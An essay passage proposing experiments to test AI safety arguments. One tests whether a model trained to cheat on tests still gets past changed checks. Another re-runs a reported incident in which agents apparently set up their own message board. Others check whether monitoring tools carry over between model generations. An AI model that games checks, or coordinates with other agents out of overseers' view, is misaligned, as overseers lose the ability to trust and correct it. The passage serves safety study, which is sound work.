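If weak fluid intelligence makes AI safer, deception should fail in unfamiliar settings. Researchers could train a model to cheat on one kind of test, then change the setting, the checks and the scoring. If the model got past the new checks almost as often as the old ones, while still doing badly on other unfamiliar problems, the safety argument would be much weaker. If its success rate fell sharply each time the checks changed, critics should accept that weak fluid intelligence protects people.

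Repeating the July incident in a sealed copy of the systems could help show whether the agents were using a trained skill or adapting. One group of agents would have practiced working together, and the other would not. If only the first group set up a message board, OpenAI's explanation would look right, and developers might prevent the behavior by changing the agents' training. If both groups did, the agents would be more adaptable than the safety argument assumes. The experiment would have to be large, because behavior that occurs in one run in 1,000 has only a 63 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 runs, and a 95 percent chance in 3,000.

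Developers could test how foreseeable a new model's abilities are by listing, before they examine it, what its training should enable it to do. Someone outside the company would then compare the list with the model's test results. Critics should worry less if several models in a row had no dangerous ability missing from their lists, and optimists should worry more if such abilities kept appearing in fields where the models had little practice.

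The risk of a sudden jump is harder to test in advance. The danger of an overhang will look smaller if new learning methods keep bringing small gains and monitoring tools built for one generation of models keep working on the next. A method that let a small model learn an unfamiliar job from a few days' experience would be a strong reason to take the danger seriously, especially if nobody could read the model's reasoning.
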